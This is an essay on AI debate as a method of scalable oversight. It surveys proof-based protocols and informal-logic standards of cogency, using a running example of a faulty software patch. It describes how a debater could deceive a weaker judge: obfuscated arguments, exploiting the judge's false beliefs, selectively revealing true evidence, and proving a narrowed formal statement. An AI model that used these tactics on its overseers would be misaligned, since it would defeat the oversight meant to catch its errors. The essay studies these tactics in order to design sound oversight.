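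1. Alice breaks the current claim into smaller claims.
2. Bob gives the probability that each smaller claim is true, supposing that the ones before it are.
3. Alice picks one of these claims and says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or right.
4. The claim she picked becomes the current claim.

In each round, the judge decides whether Bob's new probabilities are consistent with the one he gave for the claim they are meant to support. If they are inconsistent in the direction Alice predicted, she gains *r*ᵏ in round *k*, where *r* is a fixed number greater than 2. If she predicted wrongly, she loses the same amount, and if she said that Bob was right, she gets nothing. In the last round, the judge decides directly whether the remaining claim is true. Bob's reward is always the negative of Alice's. Each round counts for more than all the earlier ones together. With *r* = 3, for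 example, the first three rounds are worth 3, 9 and 27.

Bob now has a good reply to Alice's false claim about *N*, which is that it is almost certainly false. When she splits the range, he gives a probability of 0.5 that the lower half has no factor. If the lower half has none, the upper half must have one, so he gives a probability of 0 that the upper half has none either. These numbers are consistent with his first answer, because 0.5 × 0 = 0. To gain anything from the lower half, Alice must say whether 0.5 is too high or too low. She knows no more about this than Bob does, so her guess is no better than chance and her expected reward is about zero.

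Brown-Cohen and Irving prove that Bob can do this more generally. Even when finding the flaw would take far too long, he can efficiently produce probabilities that Alice cannot distinguish from the truth. They construct his strategy by playing Alice against herself and repeatedly adjusting the estimates. Since Alice gains almost nothing by lying and can secure some reward by telling the truth, she does best to be honest.

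The guarantee for an honest Alice also requires stability, the assumption that the main conclusion does not depend on very small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims. Without it, an honest debater with a long proof can lose to an opponent who doubts every step a little. Suppose Alice defends a true conclusion with 100 true steps, all of them necessary. Bob can say that each step is 99% likely, so the conclusion is only 37% likely. His numbers are consistent, and he is off by only one percentage point on each step. With 500 steps, he could bring the conclusion below 1% in the same way.

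The reward ratio *r* must also be at least 1/ε, where ε is the largest error the argument can tolerate. If Alice's arguments can tolerate errors of up to one percentage point, *r* must be at least 100, which makes the tenth round worth at least 10¹⁸ times as much as the first. Brown-Cohen and Irving themselves say that the protocol as written may be too restrictive for a working training method.

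Stable arguments look more like a collection of evidence than a proof. In Brown-Cohen and Irving's example, if Bob believes each smaller claim with 90% probability, he should believe the main claim with, say, 95%. They prove that such arguments exist whenever there are enough independent pieces of evidence. Their proof uses a method of correcting errors by majority vote that goes back to von Neumann. For example, if three independent sources are each right 90% of the time, at least two of them will be right about 97% of the time.

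But somebody has to establish that the evidence is independent. Suppose Debater A supports the patch with its 400 tests, a colleague's review and the approval of a second AI system. If all three missed the case of empty lists, they count as one piece of evidence on that point. Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open whether a human judge could detect such a shared gap, and how often independent evidence is available in practice.

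Barnes praised the technical work but did not think it should change many minds about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem, because the protocol does not solve the original examples. Barnes reads the stability condition as ruling out any argument in which errors can accumulate, including a proof that needs all of its steps. Jacob Pfau replied that many people who knew about the problem had not realised that it affects only completeness, and that they should learn something from the result. Both points seem right. Under prover-estimator debate, a debater gains nothing by defending a false claim with an obfuscated argument, but the protocol does not let a judge accept a true claim whose only known justification is long and fragile.

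### Arguments that can survive a few mistakes

Li and colleagues turn this limitation into an explicit rule. In their protocol, Alice breaks her claim into smaller claims and says which of them are true. If Bob shows that her argument is too sensitive, meaning that it would take too few errors to overturn it, she loses at once. Otherwise he picks one of the smaller claims at random, and the debate continues on that claim.

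In their example, an AI agent doing social science research claims that a statistical assumption is justified. Suppose everyone agrees to accept this claim if most of the relevant published papers are correct and support it. Alice says that 66 of 99 papers do. If the true number is below 50, at least 17 of her 66 must be wrong, so Bob has at least a 17 in 66 chance (about 26%) of finding a bad one by checking one at random. If she had said 50 of 99, one bad paper could reverse the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50.

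A linear program gives each smaller claim a weight of zero or more and makes the sum of the weights as small as possible, while requiring any set of errors that would reverse the conclusion to have a total weight of at least 1. That smallest sum is the sensitivity, ρ (formally called fractional block sensitivity). If Bob picks a claim with probability proportional to its weight, and errors have reversed the conclusion, his chance of picking a false claim is at least 1/ρ.

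| Alice's argument | Fewest errors that could reverse it | Sensitivity ρ | Bob's minimum chance of picking a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A majority of 99 papers, with 66 said to be in favour | 17 | 3.9 | 26% |
| A majority of 99 papers, with 50 said to be in favour | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| A proof that needs all of its 100 steps | 1 | 100 | 1% |

If the debate goes *d* levels deep, Bob catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρᵈ, where ρ is the sensitivity. With a sensitivity of 4 and three levels, this is 1 in 64, so about 190 repetitions would give a 95% chance of catching Alice at least once. Checking the whole tree, with 99 claims per level, would mean checking almost a million claims. But if each level has 100 necessary steps, Bob's chance falls to one in a million.

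This protocol works for the same class of problems as prover-estimator debate but gives stronger guarantees. Li and colleagues' result holds for each question, whereas prover-estimator debate prevents successful lying only on average over many questions. Bob also has a single strategy that works against anything Alice does, while in prover-estimator debate his winning strategy may depend on how she lies. Li and colleagues expect the single strategy to be easier to train. Bob needs to know how the conclusion depends on Alice's claims, but not which of them are false.

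They also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can use human judgment only by asking for verdicts. The theory of interactive proofs has known ways around such limits, but they would require something like reading the code that produces the human's judgments, which Li and colleagues think is implausible.

Oddly, then, a judge who wants a sound protocol will have to reject some sound arguments. In the sound arguments that logic textbooks discuss, the conclusion typically depends on every premise. That is harmless when there are three premises, or when the opponent can find the false one, but it is the worst possible structure for a long argument whose flaws nobody can find. Li and colleagues think we should be suspicious anyway of an argument that depends on every piece of evidence when each piece rests on a fuzzy human judgment.

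The patch is a case where this advice doesn't help. The claim that a program works on every input is false if the program fails on one, even if it works on most others. The error here is easy to demonstrate once someone has thought of it. Debater B can run the program on an empty list, and the judge can watch it crash.

### Errors that the protocol cannot remove

The theorems treat the human's verdict on the last small claim as correct. In the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Charlie Steiner asked what would happen if people had a systematic bias, such as rating every claim with a negative tone as improbable. Alice writes the smaller claims, so she could word them to make the human's probabilities inconsistent. Bob would then lose either for disagreeing with the human or for being inconsistent.

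Irving replied by imagining that people checked every branch of the argument instead of just one. If their biases would still lead to a bad result, a protocol that speeds up the checking will not necessarily help, though some protocols might withstand certain kinds of systematic error. Irving considers this a big issue, especially since many organisations plan to use scalable oversight for automated AI safety research, where people like to be optimistic that a new scheme will work.

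In the same discussion, Irving explains that debate also assumes Alice and Bob have similar abilities and that Bob can see either Alice's reasoning or the material she is working from. If Alice is a stronger or very different model, she may make arguments that Bob cannot answer. A judge weaker than both debaters can therefore gain a lot from debate, but this is not guaranteed if the judge's chosen critic is weaker than the system it criticises.

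People disagree about whether developers will be able to meet such conditions for systems much more capable than humans. Irving debated this with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI risk, at a conference in August 2026. According to the transcript that gustaf (2026) published, Yudkowsky expected that neither current human institutions nor anything close to them could achieve "superalignment", the alignment of such systems. Irving indicated strong disagreement. The theorems cannot settle this, because they assume an accurate judge and a well-matched opponent, and Yudkowsky's doubt is about what human institutions can achieve.

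### Proofs that a machine can check

In mathematics, a judge can sometimes rely on a long chain of deductive steps without trusting either debater. Lean is a programming language in which people and AI systems can write definitions, theorems and proofs. A small program at its core rejects a proof unless every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. A proof with a hundred thousand steps is then as reliable as one with ten, because the program checks every step and does not rely on plausibility.

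The judge does not even need to understand the proof. In October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems even a good approximate solution is hard to find. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that this proof had a Lean certificate although apparently nobody had yet understood it. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years, found the paper too badly written to read without AI help.

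Lean cannot check whether the formal statement matches the question people wanted to answer. Suppose Debater A offers a Lean proof that the patch returns the right result for every non-empty list. The proof is valid, but the patch still crashes on an empty list. A could also cover every list but define a crash as the right result for an empty one. A system rewarded for proving programs correct has an incentive to choose statements that are easy to prove. The proof is also about a mathematical description of the program, so someone has to check that the description matches the code that will run. If the proof rests on extra assumptions, a person must decide whether to accept them.

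Formal proof makes the judge's task much smaller. Debater B only has to point at the word "non-empty" in the theorem statement instead of finding an error somewhere in a long argument, and a judge who cannot read the code can see why that word matters. But many questions have no formal statement to prove. Whether a statistical assumption is justified depends on the quality of the published papers, and a person who reads them has to decide how much support is enough.

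## What does cogency require of an argument?

Most arguments outside mathematics have no formal statement to prove, and the people who make them seldom claim that the conclusion follows with certainty. In the 1970s a group of philosophers, mainly in Canada and the United States, began looking for a standard suited to such arguments. Their field became known as informal logic, and its best-known standard is cogency.

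### Why logicians wanted another standard

Blair (2004) recalls that informal logic began partly as a reaction against the way universities taught students to assess arguments. J. Anthony Blair and Ralph Johnson, philosophers at the University of Windsor, surveyed 53 logic textbooks for a chapter reprinted in Johnson's *The Rise of Informal Logic* (1996). Of the 25 published before 1970, 16 treated every argument as either deductive or inductive and assessed it by the rules for that type. Of the 28 published from 1970 to 1978, only 11 did so, and 14 taught informal logic alone.

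Many of the newer books used real arguments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic* lists newspapers, advertisements and political campaigns among the sources of Howard Kahane's *Logic and Contemporary Rhetoric* (1971). Arguments from such sources are rambling and incomplete, so someone has to rewrite them as premises and a conclusion before anyone can test them for validity. The philosopher Michael Scriven objected that this rewriting is about as debatable as judging the original argument. Debater A's unstated premise causes the same difficulty.

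Johnson and Blair thought there were logical standards "not captured by the categories of deductive validity, soundness and inductive strength". They proposed in their textbook *Logical Self-Defense* (1977) that an argument's premises should be relevant, sufficient and acceptable. Two reviewers argued against publishing the manuscript, according to *Logically Defending for Publication* (2010), but its criteria later influenced textbooks and research.

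The philosopher Trudy Govier based her version on theirs. In *Arguing Forever?*, Govier (1997) says that a cogent argument has premises that are rationally acceptable to its audience, are relevant to the conclusion and together provide good grounds for it. Damer (2009), in *Attacking Faulty Reasoning*, keeps relevance, acceptability and sufficiency, and adds that an argument must have a proper structure and must rebut the strongest criticisms against it.

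### What each condition requires

Blair, in *Judging Arguments*, defines acceptability for premises that the arguer gives no further reasons for. Such a premise is acceptable to people who are entitled to accept it. They may know it or have good grounds for believing it, it may be common knowledge around them, or it may follow from other things they are entitled to accept. People can refuse premises they ought to accept and accept premises they are not entitled to, so acceptability is not the same as what a judge happens to believe. Philosophers disagree about whether a premise should also have to be true.

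A reason is relevant if, in the absence of any other grounds, its truth would make the conclusion more likely or more plausible. Blair treats relevance as a yes-or-no matter and considers the strength of the support under sufficiency. For example, the fact that a patch passed a test is relevant to whether the patch is correct, but the fact that its author is left-handed is not.

Sufficiency requires enough evidence of the right kinds to entitle the audience to accept the conclusion, with any qualification the arguer gives it, such as "probably". How much is enough depends on the claim. One example gives hardly any support to a generalisation about a whole class, but it can prove that something is possible. A well-drawn sample of 2,000 people can support a probabilistic claim about 350 million. Blair adds that sufficiency depends on whether the arguer has dealt with the reasons against the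 conclusion.

Some of the conditions depend on others. Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, apply them to AI models' moral reasoning and point out that irrelevant premises cannot be sufficient, whereas acceptable and relevant premises can still be too weak. Some critics therefore call relevance redundant. Blair grants that sufficiency presupposes relevance, but replies that real arguments mix relevant and irrelevant reasons, and a judge must set the irrelevant ones aside before weighing the rest. Acceptability is a separate condition, because a premise such as "A machine has proved this patch correct" would be strong support if true, but the judge may have no reason to believe it.

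An argument can also lose a premise and still be cogent. If a debater gives four reasons and one turns out to be irrelevant or doubtful, the judge can drop it and ask whether the other three are enough. But one false premise makes the whole argument unsound, even if the conclusion follows from the others.

### Scoring the two debaters

Debater A gives two premises: all 400 tests pass, and a patch that passes its tests is correct. The first is acceptable if the judge can see the results and has no reason to suspect that somebody tampered with the tests. The second is not, because it is common knowledge that software often passes its tests and fails later. The argument as A states it therefore fails on acceptability, though its premises are relevant and would be sufficient, since the conclusion follows from them.

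A can drop the bad premise and argue that the patch is correct because it passes 400 tests. The remaining premise is acceptable and relevant, but it is now insufficient. A correct patch works on every input, and 400 inputs are only a sample. Even if they were a random sample of everything the program will receive, a patch that fails on 0.75% of inputs would have about a 5% chance of passing all 400 tests. Passing them all would be good evidence that failures are rare, but not that there are none. In fact, a programmer chose the tests and left out empty lists, so the 400 passes are weak evidence about what happens with an empty list.

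The philosopher David Hitchcock, whose view Blair reports, argues against treating every gap in an argument as a hidden premise. The step from premises to conclusion relies on some general rule that permits it. If that rule had to become another premise, the step from the enlarged set of premises would need a further rule, and so on for ever. At some point the judge has to assess the step itself. In A's case, it makes little difference whether the judge rejects the step or an unacceptable hidden premise, since the argument is not cogent on either reading.

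Debater B's premise that no test uses an empty list is relevant and easy to check. Whether it is sufficient depends on what B concludes from it.

| Argument | Acceptable? | Relevant? | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: All 400 tests pass, and a patch that passes its tests is correct, so this patch is correct | No, because patches that passed their tests have failed before | Yes | Yes |
| A: All 400 tests pass, so this patch is correct | Yes | Yes | No, because the tests leave out a kind of input |
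| B: No test uses an empty list, so the patch probably crashes on one | Yes | Yes | No, because programs often handle untested inputs |
| B: No test uses an empty list, so the tests do not show that the patch is correct | Yes | Yes | Yes |

B has a cogent criticism of A's argument but no cogent argument that the patch crashes. A judge who scores cogency can credit the criticism without accepting that the patch crashes. Scoring this way also helps with the next patch, which lacks the same test but works, because B's criticism is still correct and the claim that the patch crashes is still unsupported.

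Neither side has settled whether the patch is correct. In this situation, *Damer's Code of Intellectual Conduct* recommends suspending judgment or, if a decision seems more urgent, weighing the benefits and harms of waiting. Waiting would do little harm here, because B can run the program on an empty list, and a single crash would be enough to show that the patch is incorrect.

### Turning sufficiency into questions

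A judge who does not know the subject will find it hard to tell whether an argument offers enough evidence. The philosopher Douglas Walton made this easier by sorting arguments into types, which he called argumentation schemes, and attaching to each a set of standard objections, called critical questions. Walton, Chris Reed and Fabrizio Macagno listed 60 schemes in 2008. An argument holds at least tentatively if its critical questions are answered satisfactorily.

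One scheme is the argument from expert opinion:

1. *E* is an expert in a certain field.
2. *E* asserts *P*, which belongs to that field.
3. So *P* is plausibly true.

Suppose A adds that a senior engineer has reviewed the patch and approved it. Walton's scheme has six critical questions, which B can put to A:

| Critical question | Applied to the engineer |
|---|---|
| How credible is *E* as an expert? | How often have patches that the engineer approved failed later? |
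| Is *E* an expert in the right field? | Does the engineer know this program? |
| What did *E* assert that implies *P*? | Did the engineer say that the patch works on every input, or only that the code looks fine? |
| Is *E* personally reliable? | Did the engineer help to write the patch? |
| Do other experts agree? | Did any other reviewer object? |
| Does *E* have evidence? | Did the engineer run the patch on unusual inputs? |

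Until somebody asks one of these questions, the argument creates a presumption in favour of its conclusion. Once B asks, A has to answer or lose the support of the engineer's opinion. The judge cannot read the code, but can understand the difference between an engineer who tested the patch on an empty list and one who only glanced at it.

The judge does not need to carry Walton's catalogue around. Blair suggests describing the pattern of the argument and working out what would have to be true for any argument of that pattern to be plausible. For an inference from testing, the judge could ask:

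- Do the tests cover every kind of input that the program may receive?
- Did anyone change the tests to make them pass?
- Would the tests have failed if the patch were wrong?

The first question leads directly to the missing empty list, whereas "Are 400 tests enough?" might not, because 400 sounds like a lot. Henselmans and colleagues see another advantage for evaluating AI systems. The questions belong to the scheme, so a model's choice of argument determines which objections it has to answer.

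But asking questions takes little effort. If B gains whenever A leaves a question unanswered, B will learn to ask all six about every expert, including excellent ones. A judge could reduce this by requiring B to give some reason for doubt or by letting B press only one question. A's answers are also claims and may be false.

Some philosophers doubt that expert opinion deserves even a presumption in its favour. *Two Types of Arguments from Position to Know* (Botting, 2018) summarises Moti Mizrahi's argument that appeals to expert opinion are weak, because evidence on expertise shows that an expert's assertion does not make a claim significantly more likely to be true. If that holds in some field, an appeal to an expert there is weak even when the expert is qualified, sincere and accurately quoted, so the judge should care most about the expert's track record and the evidence behind the opinion.

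### The duty to answer objections

Johnson later argued that an argument needs more than good premises. He held that the purpose of arguing is to persuade people rationally, and that some of those people will draw a different conclusion from the same evidence. An argument therefore needs a second part, which he called the dialectical tier, where the arguer answers well-known objections and deals with alternative positions. Damer's rebuttal criterion similarly requires an effective answer to every serious criticism the arguer can anticipate.

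People are not very good at supplying these criticisms themselves. Govier cites Deanna Kuhn's interviews with 160 people, aged 14 to 70, about what causes unemployment, failure at school and a return to crime after prison. Half of them could not state an objection to their own view, and between 30% and 40% could not describe a different view. In AI debate, an opponent supplies the criticisms and has a reason to do it well.

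Govier supports Johnson's idea but thinks he asks for the impossible. Objections usually arise after someone makes an argument, so the argument cannot already contain replies to all of them. Each reply is also a new argument, which may need its own replies. She prefers to separate the main argument from the supplementary arguments that defend or amend it. In her terms, an arguer makes an Exhaustive Case by answering every objection and alternative position raised so far, and a Good Case by answering only the significant ones.

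Govier gives two rough signs that an objection is significant: it would refute the position or seriously undermine the argument if it were right, and the audience takes it seriously. She thinks arguers should answer even a silly objection if their audience seems to find it important. B's point about empty lists shows both signs, so A owes the judge a reply, and repeating that 400 tests passed does not answer it. A complaint about variable names would not matter unless the judge took it seriously.

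The Exhaustive Case would make a poor rule for scoring AI debates because it has the same fault as penalising dropped arguments. A Good Case avoids this fault, but the judge must then decide which objections are significant. A judge who cannot read the code may dismiss the objection about the empty list as a technicality, and Govier does not claim to have solved the problem of telling significant objections from the rest.

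### Where the named fallacies belong

A fallacy is a common type of faulty argument. Johnson and Blair matched one broad fallacy to each of their conditions, as Hitchcock (2014) notes in *Groundwork in the Theory of Argumentation*: irrelevant reason, problematic premise and hasty conclusion. Damer went further and defined a fallacy as a violation of one or more of his five criteria. He sorts sixty of them on this basis, including the following:

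| Criterion | Some fallacies that violate it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Arguing in a circle, incompatible premises, affirming the consequent | "The patch is correct because it contains no errors." |
| Relevance | Appeal to tradition, appeal to common opinion, manipulation of emotions | "The team gave up their weekend to write this patch." |
| Acceptability | Equivocation, false alternatives, wishful thinking | "Either the patch is correct or testing is worthless." |
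| Sufficiency | Insufficient sample, unrepresentative data, arguing from ignorance | "Nobody has shown that the patch handles empty lists, so it doesn't." |
| Rebuttal | Straw man, red herring, personal attack | "My opponent thinks we should never trust tests." |

Both debaters' main mistakes violate the sufficiency requirement. A relies on unrepresentative data, and B argues from ignorance by treating a missing test as evidence of a crash.

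Damer classes begging the question as a structural flaw, because the argument assumes what it sets out to prove. Govier's version has no condition for structure, but it can still exclude this fallacy. "The patch is correct because it is correct" has a relevant premise that guarantees its conclusion. However, a judge who doubts the conclusion has the same reason to doubt the premise, so the premise is not acceptable. The argument may be sound, but it is never cogent for a judge who does not already have grounds to believe its conclusion.

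Other fallacies are harder to place. Johnson suspected that personal attacks and straw men belong to the dialectical tier, since they are ways of treating opponents badly. Govier replied that they can occur in a main argument too. If someone argues against selling a Canadian nuclear reactor to China mainly because the Canadian government is greedy, they have made a personal attack without answering any objection.

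According to Blair, most philosophers who write about fallacies now regard them as misuses of otherwise useful types of argument. An appeal to an expert may be reasonable or fallacious, depending on how the arguer would answer the critical questions. So judges should give a debater no credit for calling something an "appeal to authority" until the debater has said what is wrong with this authority. Blair also doubts that an argument is good merely because it contains no fallacy.

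### How much evidence is enough?

About thirty years after *Logical Self-Defense*, Blair wrote in *Relevance, Acceptability, and Sufficiency Today* that critics had objected to each of the three criteria, and that the criteria still had a place "but in much-modified roles".

Sufficiency is an obvious target for manipulation because it has no fixed threshold. In law, for example, *Fallacies and Standards of Truth* explains that civil cases require a preponderance of the evidence, while criminal cases require proof beyond reasonable doubt. The same evidence could be enough to win a lawsuit but too weak for a conviction. A judge who can choose the threshold after reading a debate can pick the one that produces the verdict it already prefers, and debaters will learn to argue about the threshold.

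The threshold should vary, but somebody can set it before the debate starts. Suppose that installing a correct patch brings a benefit *G*, installing a faulty one does damage *L*, and doing nothing costs nothing. If the patch is correct with probability *p*, installing it is worthwhile on average when

*p* > *L* / (*L* + *G*)

A faulty patch to a computer game might do nine times as much damage as a correct one does good. The threshold for accepting the patch would then be a 0.9 probability that it is correct. For a hospital's drug records, a faulty patch might do 99 times as much damage, which would raise the threshold to 0.99. Evidence that makes a patch 95% likely to be correct would therefore be enough for the game but not for the drug records.

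The judge does not need to know the threshold. It can report a probability, as the judges in Michael and colleagues' experiments did, and the people responsible for the program can decide whether to install the patch. This separates the question of fact from the question of what to do, where people may disagree because of their values. Blair points out that people who weigh the relevant values differently may still disagree after a thorough discussion, and "sufficiency" can then mean only that each side has made its best case. However, the judge has to report sensible probabilities, which is a difficult skill.

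### Cogent arguments for false conclusions

Govier accepts that a cogent argument can have a false conclusion, for two reasons. A premise may fit everything anyone knows and later turn out to be false. Or the premises may all be true and give good grounds for the conclusion without guaranteeing it. Suppose A adds tests for empty lists, two independent engineers approve the patch, and it then fails on lists with more than a billion entries, which nobody had considered. A's argument for the patch may have been cogent even though the patch was faulty. For the same reasons, two people can have cogent arguments for opposite conclusions.

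Soundness rules this out by definition, but a judge who cannot establish that the premises are true has to rely on what is reasonable to believe, whichever standard it claims to apply. Govier responds that few of the issues people argue about are settled permanently. A case can be good at a particular time and still need amending after the next objection.

That attitude is reasonable between people who want to find the truth, but training rewards a debater for finding the exceptions. Suppose only one wrong answer in twenty has a cogent argument in its favour. A system that considers twenty wrong answers, and can recognise such an argument, has about a 64% chance of finding at least one, if the answers are independent. A judge who had learned from ordinary human writing how often cogent arguments are right would then trust this system too much. The opponent's objections matter more here than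 in Govier's setting, because the opponent may be able to identify the flaw that makes this argument an exception.

Damer's code also requires people to reopen a question when someone finds a flaw that raises new doubts about the conclusion. Someone who installed a patch because of the judge's verdict can remove it, but if the verdict was a training reward, the system may have learned from the faulty argument long before anyone finds the flaw.

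## To whom must a premise be acceptable, and after which objections?

A cogent argument needs premises that are acceptable, relevant and sufficient, but "acceptable" has at least three meanings in the literature on argument. It can mean that the audience believes a premise, or that the audience could reasonably believe it. Computer scientists also call a whole argument acceptable if someone could answer every objection to it.

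In the debate about the patch, a premise can be acceptable in one of these senses and not in another. Debater B has pointed out that no test uses an empty list. Suppose Debater A replies that this does not matter, because the program rejects empty lists before the patched code runs. The reply is false, but the judge cannot read all the code and may believe it. That belief may be unreasonable if A has offered nothing besides its word, and the reply may not survive if B can find a good objection to it.

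### What the audience accepts

The Australian philosopher Charles Hamblin made the best-known case for judging arguments by what their audience believes. In *Fallacies* (1970) he described three sets of criteria, which he called alethic (about truth), epistemic (about knowledge) and dialectical (about acceptance). Course notes on the book from McMaster University set them side by side:

| | Alethic | Epistemic | Dialectical |
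|---|---|---|---|
| Premises | True | Known to be true | Accepted |
| Inference | Conclusion follows reasonably immediately | Conclusion follows clearly | Step is of an accepted kind |
| Unstated premises | Of a kind one may leave out | Taken for granted | Accepted as ones to leave out |
| Conclusion | No condition | In doubt without the argument | Not accepted without the argument |

The last row covers begging the question. The alethic criteria allow it, but the other two sets do not, because the same statement would have to be both known and in doubt, or both accepted and not accepted.

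Hamblin thought that requiring a premise to be true was too weak a standard, since a true premise that nobody knows to be true helps nobody to learn anything. But requiring it to be known was too strong, he thought, because people usually have to argue from less than knowledge. *Wittgenstein's Influence On Hamblin's Concept Of 'Dialectical'* (2010) traces how he settled on acceptance by the person at whom the argument is aimed. To convince someone, you have to start from something they already believe, whether or not it is true. Hamblin allowed that threats, torture and hypnotism also produce conviction and may fall outside logic, but he held that arguing from what the other person grants has rational criteria of its own.

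His deeper reason was that truth and validity are what he called "onlookers' concepts". Anyone who says that a premise is true, and not merely accepted, has to step outside the discussion, where they have only their own beliefs to go by. Žagar, in *Fallacies: do we 'use' them or 'commit' them?*, concludes from such passages that everyday communication has no universal criteria for what counts as a fallacy.

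Hamblin's point about onlookers applies rather well to AI debate. In an experiment, the researchers are onlookers with an answer key. When an AI system does work that nobody else can check, there is no answer key, and only the judge's beliefs remain. This doesn't show that the judge's beliefs are a good standard. According to the McMaster notes, Hamblin was describing how people appraise arguments, not how they should.

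Rewarding debaters by acceptance invites judge hacking, since any false belief the judge holds counts as a good premise. If the judge happens to think that programs normally reject empty lists early on, then A's false reply is a good argument by this standard, and B, who is right, has to correct that belief before making any progress.

The philosophers John Biro and Harvey Siegel make a more general objection in *In Defense of the Objective Epistemic Approach to Argumentation* (2006). They argue that a good argument can't simply be one that persuades, because it makes sense to say that somebody persuaded an audience with a bad argument. An argument can also fail to persuade for reasons unrelated to its quality, such as an obtuse listener or a noisy room.

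### Better audiences and agreed starting points

One way to keep audience acceptance as the standard is to choose a better audience. In *The New Rhetoric* (1958), Chaïm Perelman and Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca distinguished arguments that aim to persuade a particular audience from arguments that claim the assent of a "universal audience" of all reasonable people. Nobody can assemble this audience, so each speaker has to imagine it, and they accepted that different people and cultures imagine it differently. Lumer (2005) still groups their theory with Hamblin's, as theories on which arguing aims to make the audience believe something.

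A judge could ask whether every reasonable person would accept a premise. This should rule out some bad premises, such as those that appeal to the judge's nationality or to something the judge said earlier. It won't rule out A's reply, because a judge who finds the reply plausible will imagine reasonable people who find it plausible too, and A can encourage this by adding that any competent programmer would agree. Several real judges with different backgrounds would be a better test, as long as they don't all make the same mistakes.

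Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst looked instead to what the two sides agree on. Their theory, pragma-dialectics, treats argument as part of a discussion that should resolve a difference of opinion. The parties establish what they disagree about, agree on rules and starting points, argue, and then settle whether the original claim has held up. In *A Pragma-Dialectical Response to Objectivist Epistemic Challenges*, Garssen and van Laar (2010) say that on this view an arguer may stop giving reasons on reaching the agreed starting points.

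Siegel and Biro (2010) reply in *The pragma-dialectician's dilemma* that two people can share unjustified beliefs, or bad ways of reasoning, and then resolve their dispute by the rules in favour of a conclusion nobody should believe. Garssen (2023) answers in *A Reaction to Critique from the Epistemological Sidelines* that the procedure is meant only to test whether a claim can withstand criticism, not to produce a final justification or even agreement that the claim is acceptable.

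Siegel and Biro had already objected to relying on criticism alone. In their example, someone claims that Amsterdam is the most crowded city in Europe. One critic replies that it has the lowest population density of any European city, and another that it has many beautiful canals. Both have criticised the claim, but only the remark about density would count against it, and only if there is reason to believe that remark. So the parties still need some way to tell good criticism from bad. That seems right, and it matters more for AI debate than for a seminar, because an AI debater can produce irrelevant objections indefinitely. Huss (2005) defends the consensus approach on the ground that it gives people advice they can use in a real argument, and thinks the epistemic approach does no better at this.

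Agreement can still be useful evidence in an AI debate if it is between the debaters. When the debate is zero-sum, a side that knows a decisive premise is false has a strong reason to contest it. A judge should therefore trust a premise that both sides grant more than one that merely sounds right. But neither debater will contest a false premise that both believe. For example, if both are copies of one model, they may share a false belief about how the program handles empty lists, and the judge will hear no objection to it.

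### What it is reasonable to accept

Most informal logicians use "acceptable" to mean more than "accepted". In *Why Do We Need a Theory of Acceptability?*, the first chapter of *Acceptable Premises*, Freeman (2004) says that the subject is whether an audience should accept a statement, not the statement's "marketability". Freeman borrows the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen's distinction between believing and accepting. Believing something means being disposed to feel that it is true, while accepting it means using it as a premise in deciding what to do or think, whatever one feels. A judge can therefore refuse to accept a premise, in this sense, even if it finds the premise entirely convincing.

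Govier's textbook gives a list of grounds, any one of which makes a premise acceptable. Allen (2013), in *Trudy Govier and Premise Adequacy*, quotes the list in full. Here it is with what each ground would require for A's claim that the program rejects empty lists before the patched code runs:

| Ground | What it would require here |
|---|---|
| A cogent argument for the premise | An argument from the code that runs before the patch |
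| Support elsewhere, which somebody points out | A reference to a document that establishes the point |
| A priori knowledge (knowledge that needs no observation) | Not available for a claim about one particular program |
| Common knowledge | Not available, because programs differ |
| Appropriate testimony | A plausible report, from a reliable witness, of what the witness experienced |
| Appropriate authority | The word of a credible expert on a point where the experts agree |

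An audience can also accept a premise for the sake of argument, but then the conclusion is only provisional. Govier would reject a premise if, for example, reliable knowledge refutes it, it contradicts another premise, or it is too vague for anyone to say what evidence would settle it. Allen adds that acceptability depends on the audience and the time. A premise can therefore be acceptable when A states it but unacceptable once B has replied.

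Testimony is the easiest ground for an AI debater to offer for a premise. Suppose debater A says that it ran the program on an empty list and got a polite error message. The report is plausible and concerns only what A observed, which would usually be enough in ordinary life. *A Critical-Rationalist Approach To Premise Acceptability* (2010) argues that people accept what others tell them unless they have a reason not to, and need no further justification. But a judge always has a reason to doubt a debater whose reward depends on the verdict. The error message itself, from a run that the judge can repeat, would be much better evidence than A's account.

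Freeman's theory is about basic premises, those the arguer gives no argument for. According to *Acceptable Premises* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, such a premise is acceptable to a challenger if there is a presumption in its favour, so that the challenger must either concede it or make a case against it. The presumption comes from the source of the belief, such as perception, memory or intuition. The source should be reliable, directed at truth, and working properly in suitable conditions. It is enough for the challenger to have good evidence for the premise and know of none against it, without proving that the source meets these requirements.

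Rational acceptability can fail a weak judge because the judge is unaware of a great deal and the debaters choose most of what it sees. Suppose A shows the judge ten lines of code that do reject empty lists, but leaves out a setting that switches those lines off. The judge has good evidence for A's reply and none against it, so it reaches the wrong conclusion without making a mistake in reasoning. In Irving and colleagues' experiment with handwritten digits, the dishonest program likewise won some games by choosing which true pixels to reveal.

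### How much checking is enough?

In *The Pragmatic Dimension of Premise Acceptability*, Freeman (2002) adds a condition about the consequences of a mistake, which comes from the philosopher D. S. Clarke. He compares two people with similarly ordinary evidence. One hears what sounds like the tick of a bedroom clock, takes it to be time to get up, and is an hour early because the sound came from a radiator. The other is a juror in a capital trial who has heard a single eyewitness. The sleeper loses a few minutes' rest, but the juror's mistake could kill an innocent person. So the juror should ask for more evidence before using the testimony as a premise, while the sleeper need not.

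Under Freeman's condition, a premise is acceptable only if the expected cost of getting more evidence is higher than the expected cost of being wrong. Suppose there is a 10% chance that A's reply is false, and that installing a faulty patch would cost £5,000. The expected cost of accepting the reply is then £500. If running the program on an empty list costs £1, the judge should not accept the reply until somebody has done so. Even if the chance of error were one in a thousand, the expected cost would be £5, so the test would still be worth running.

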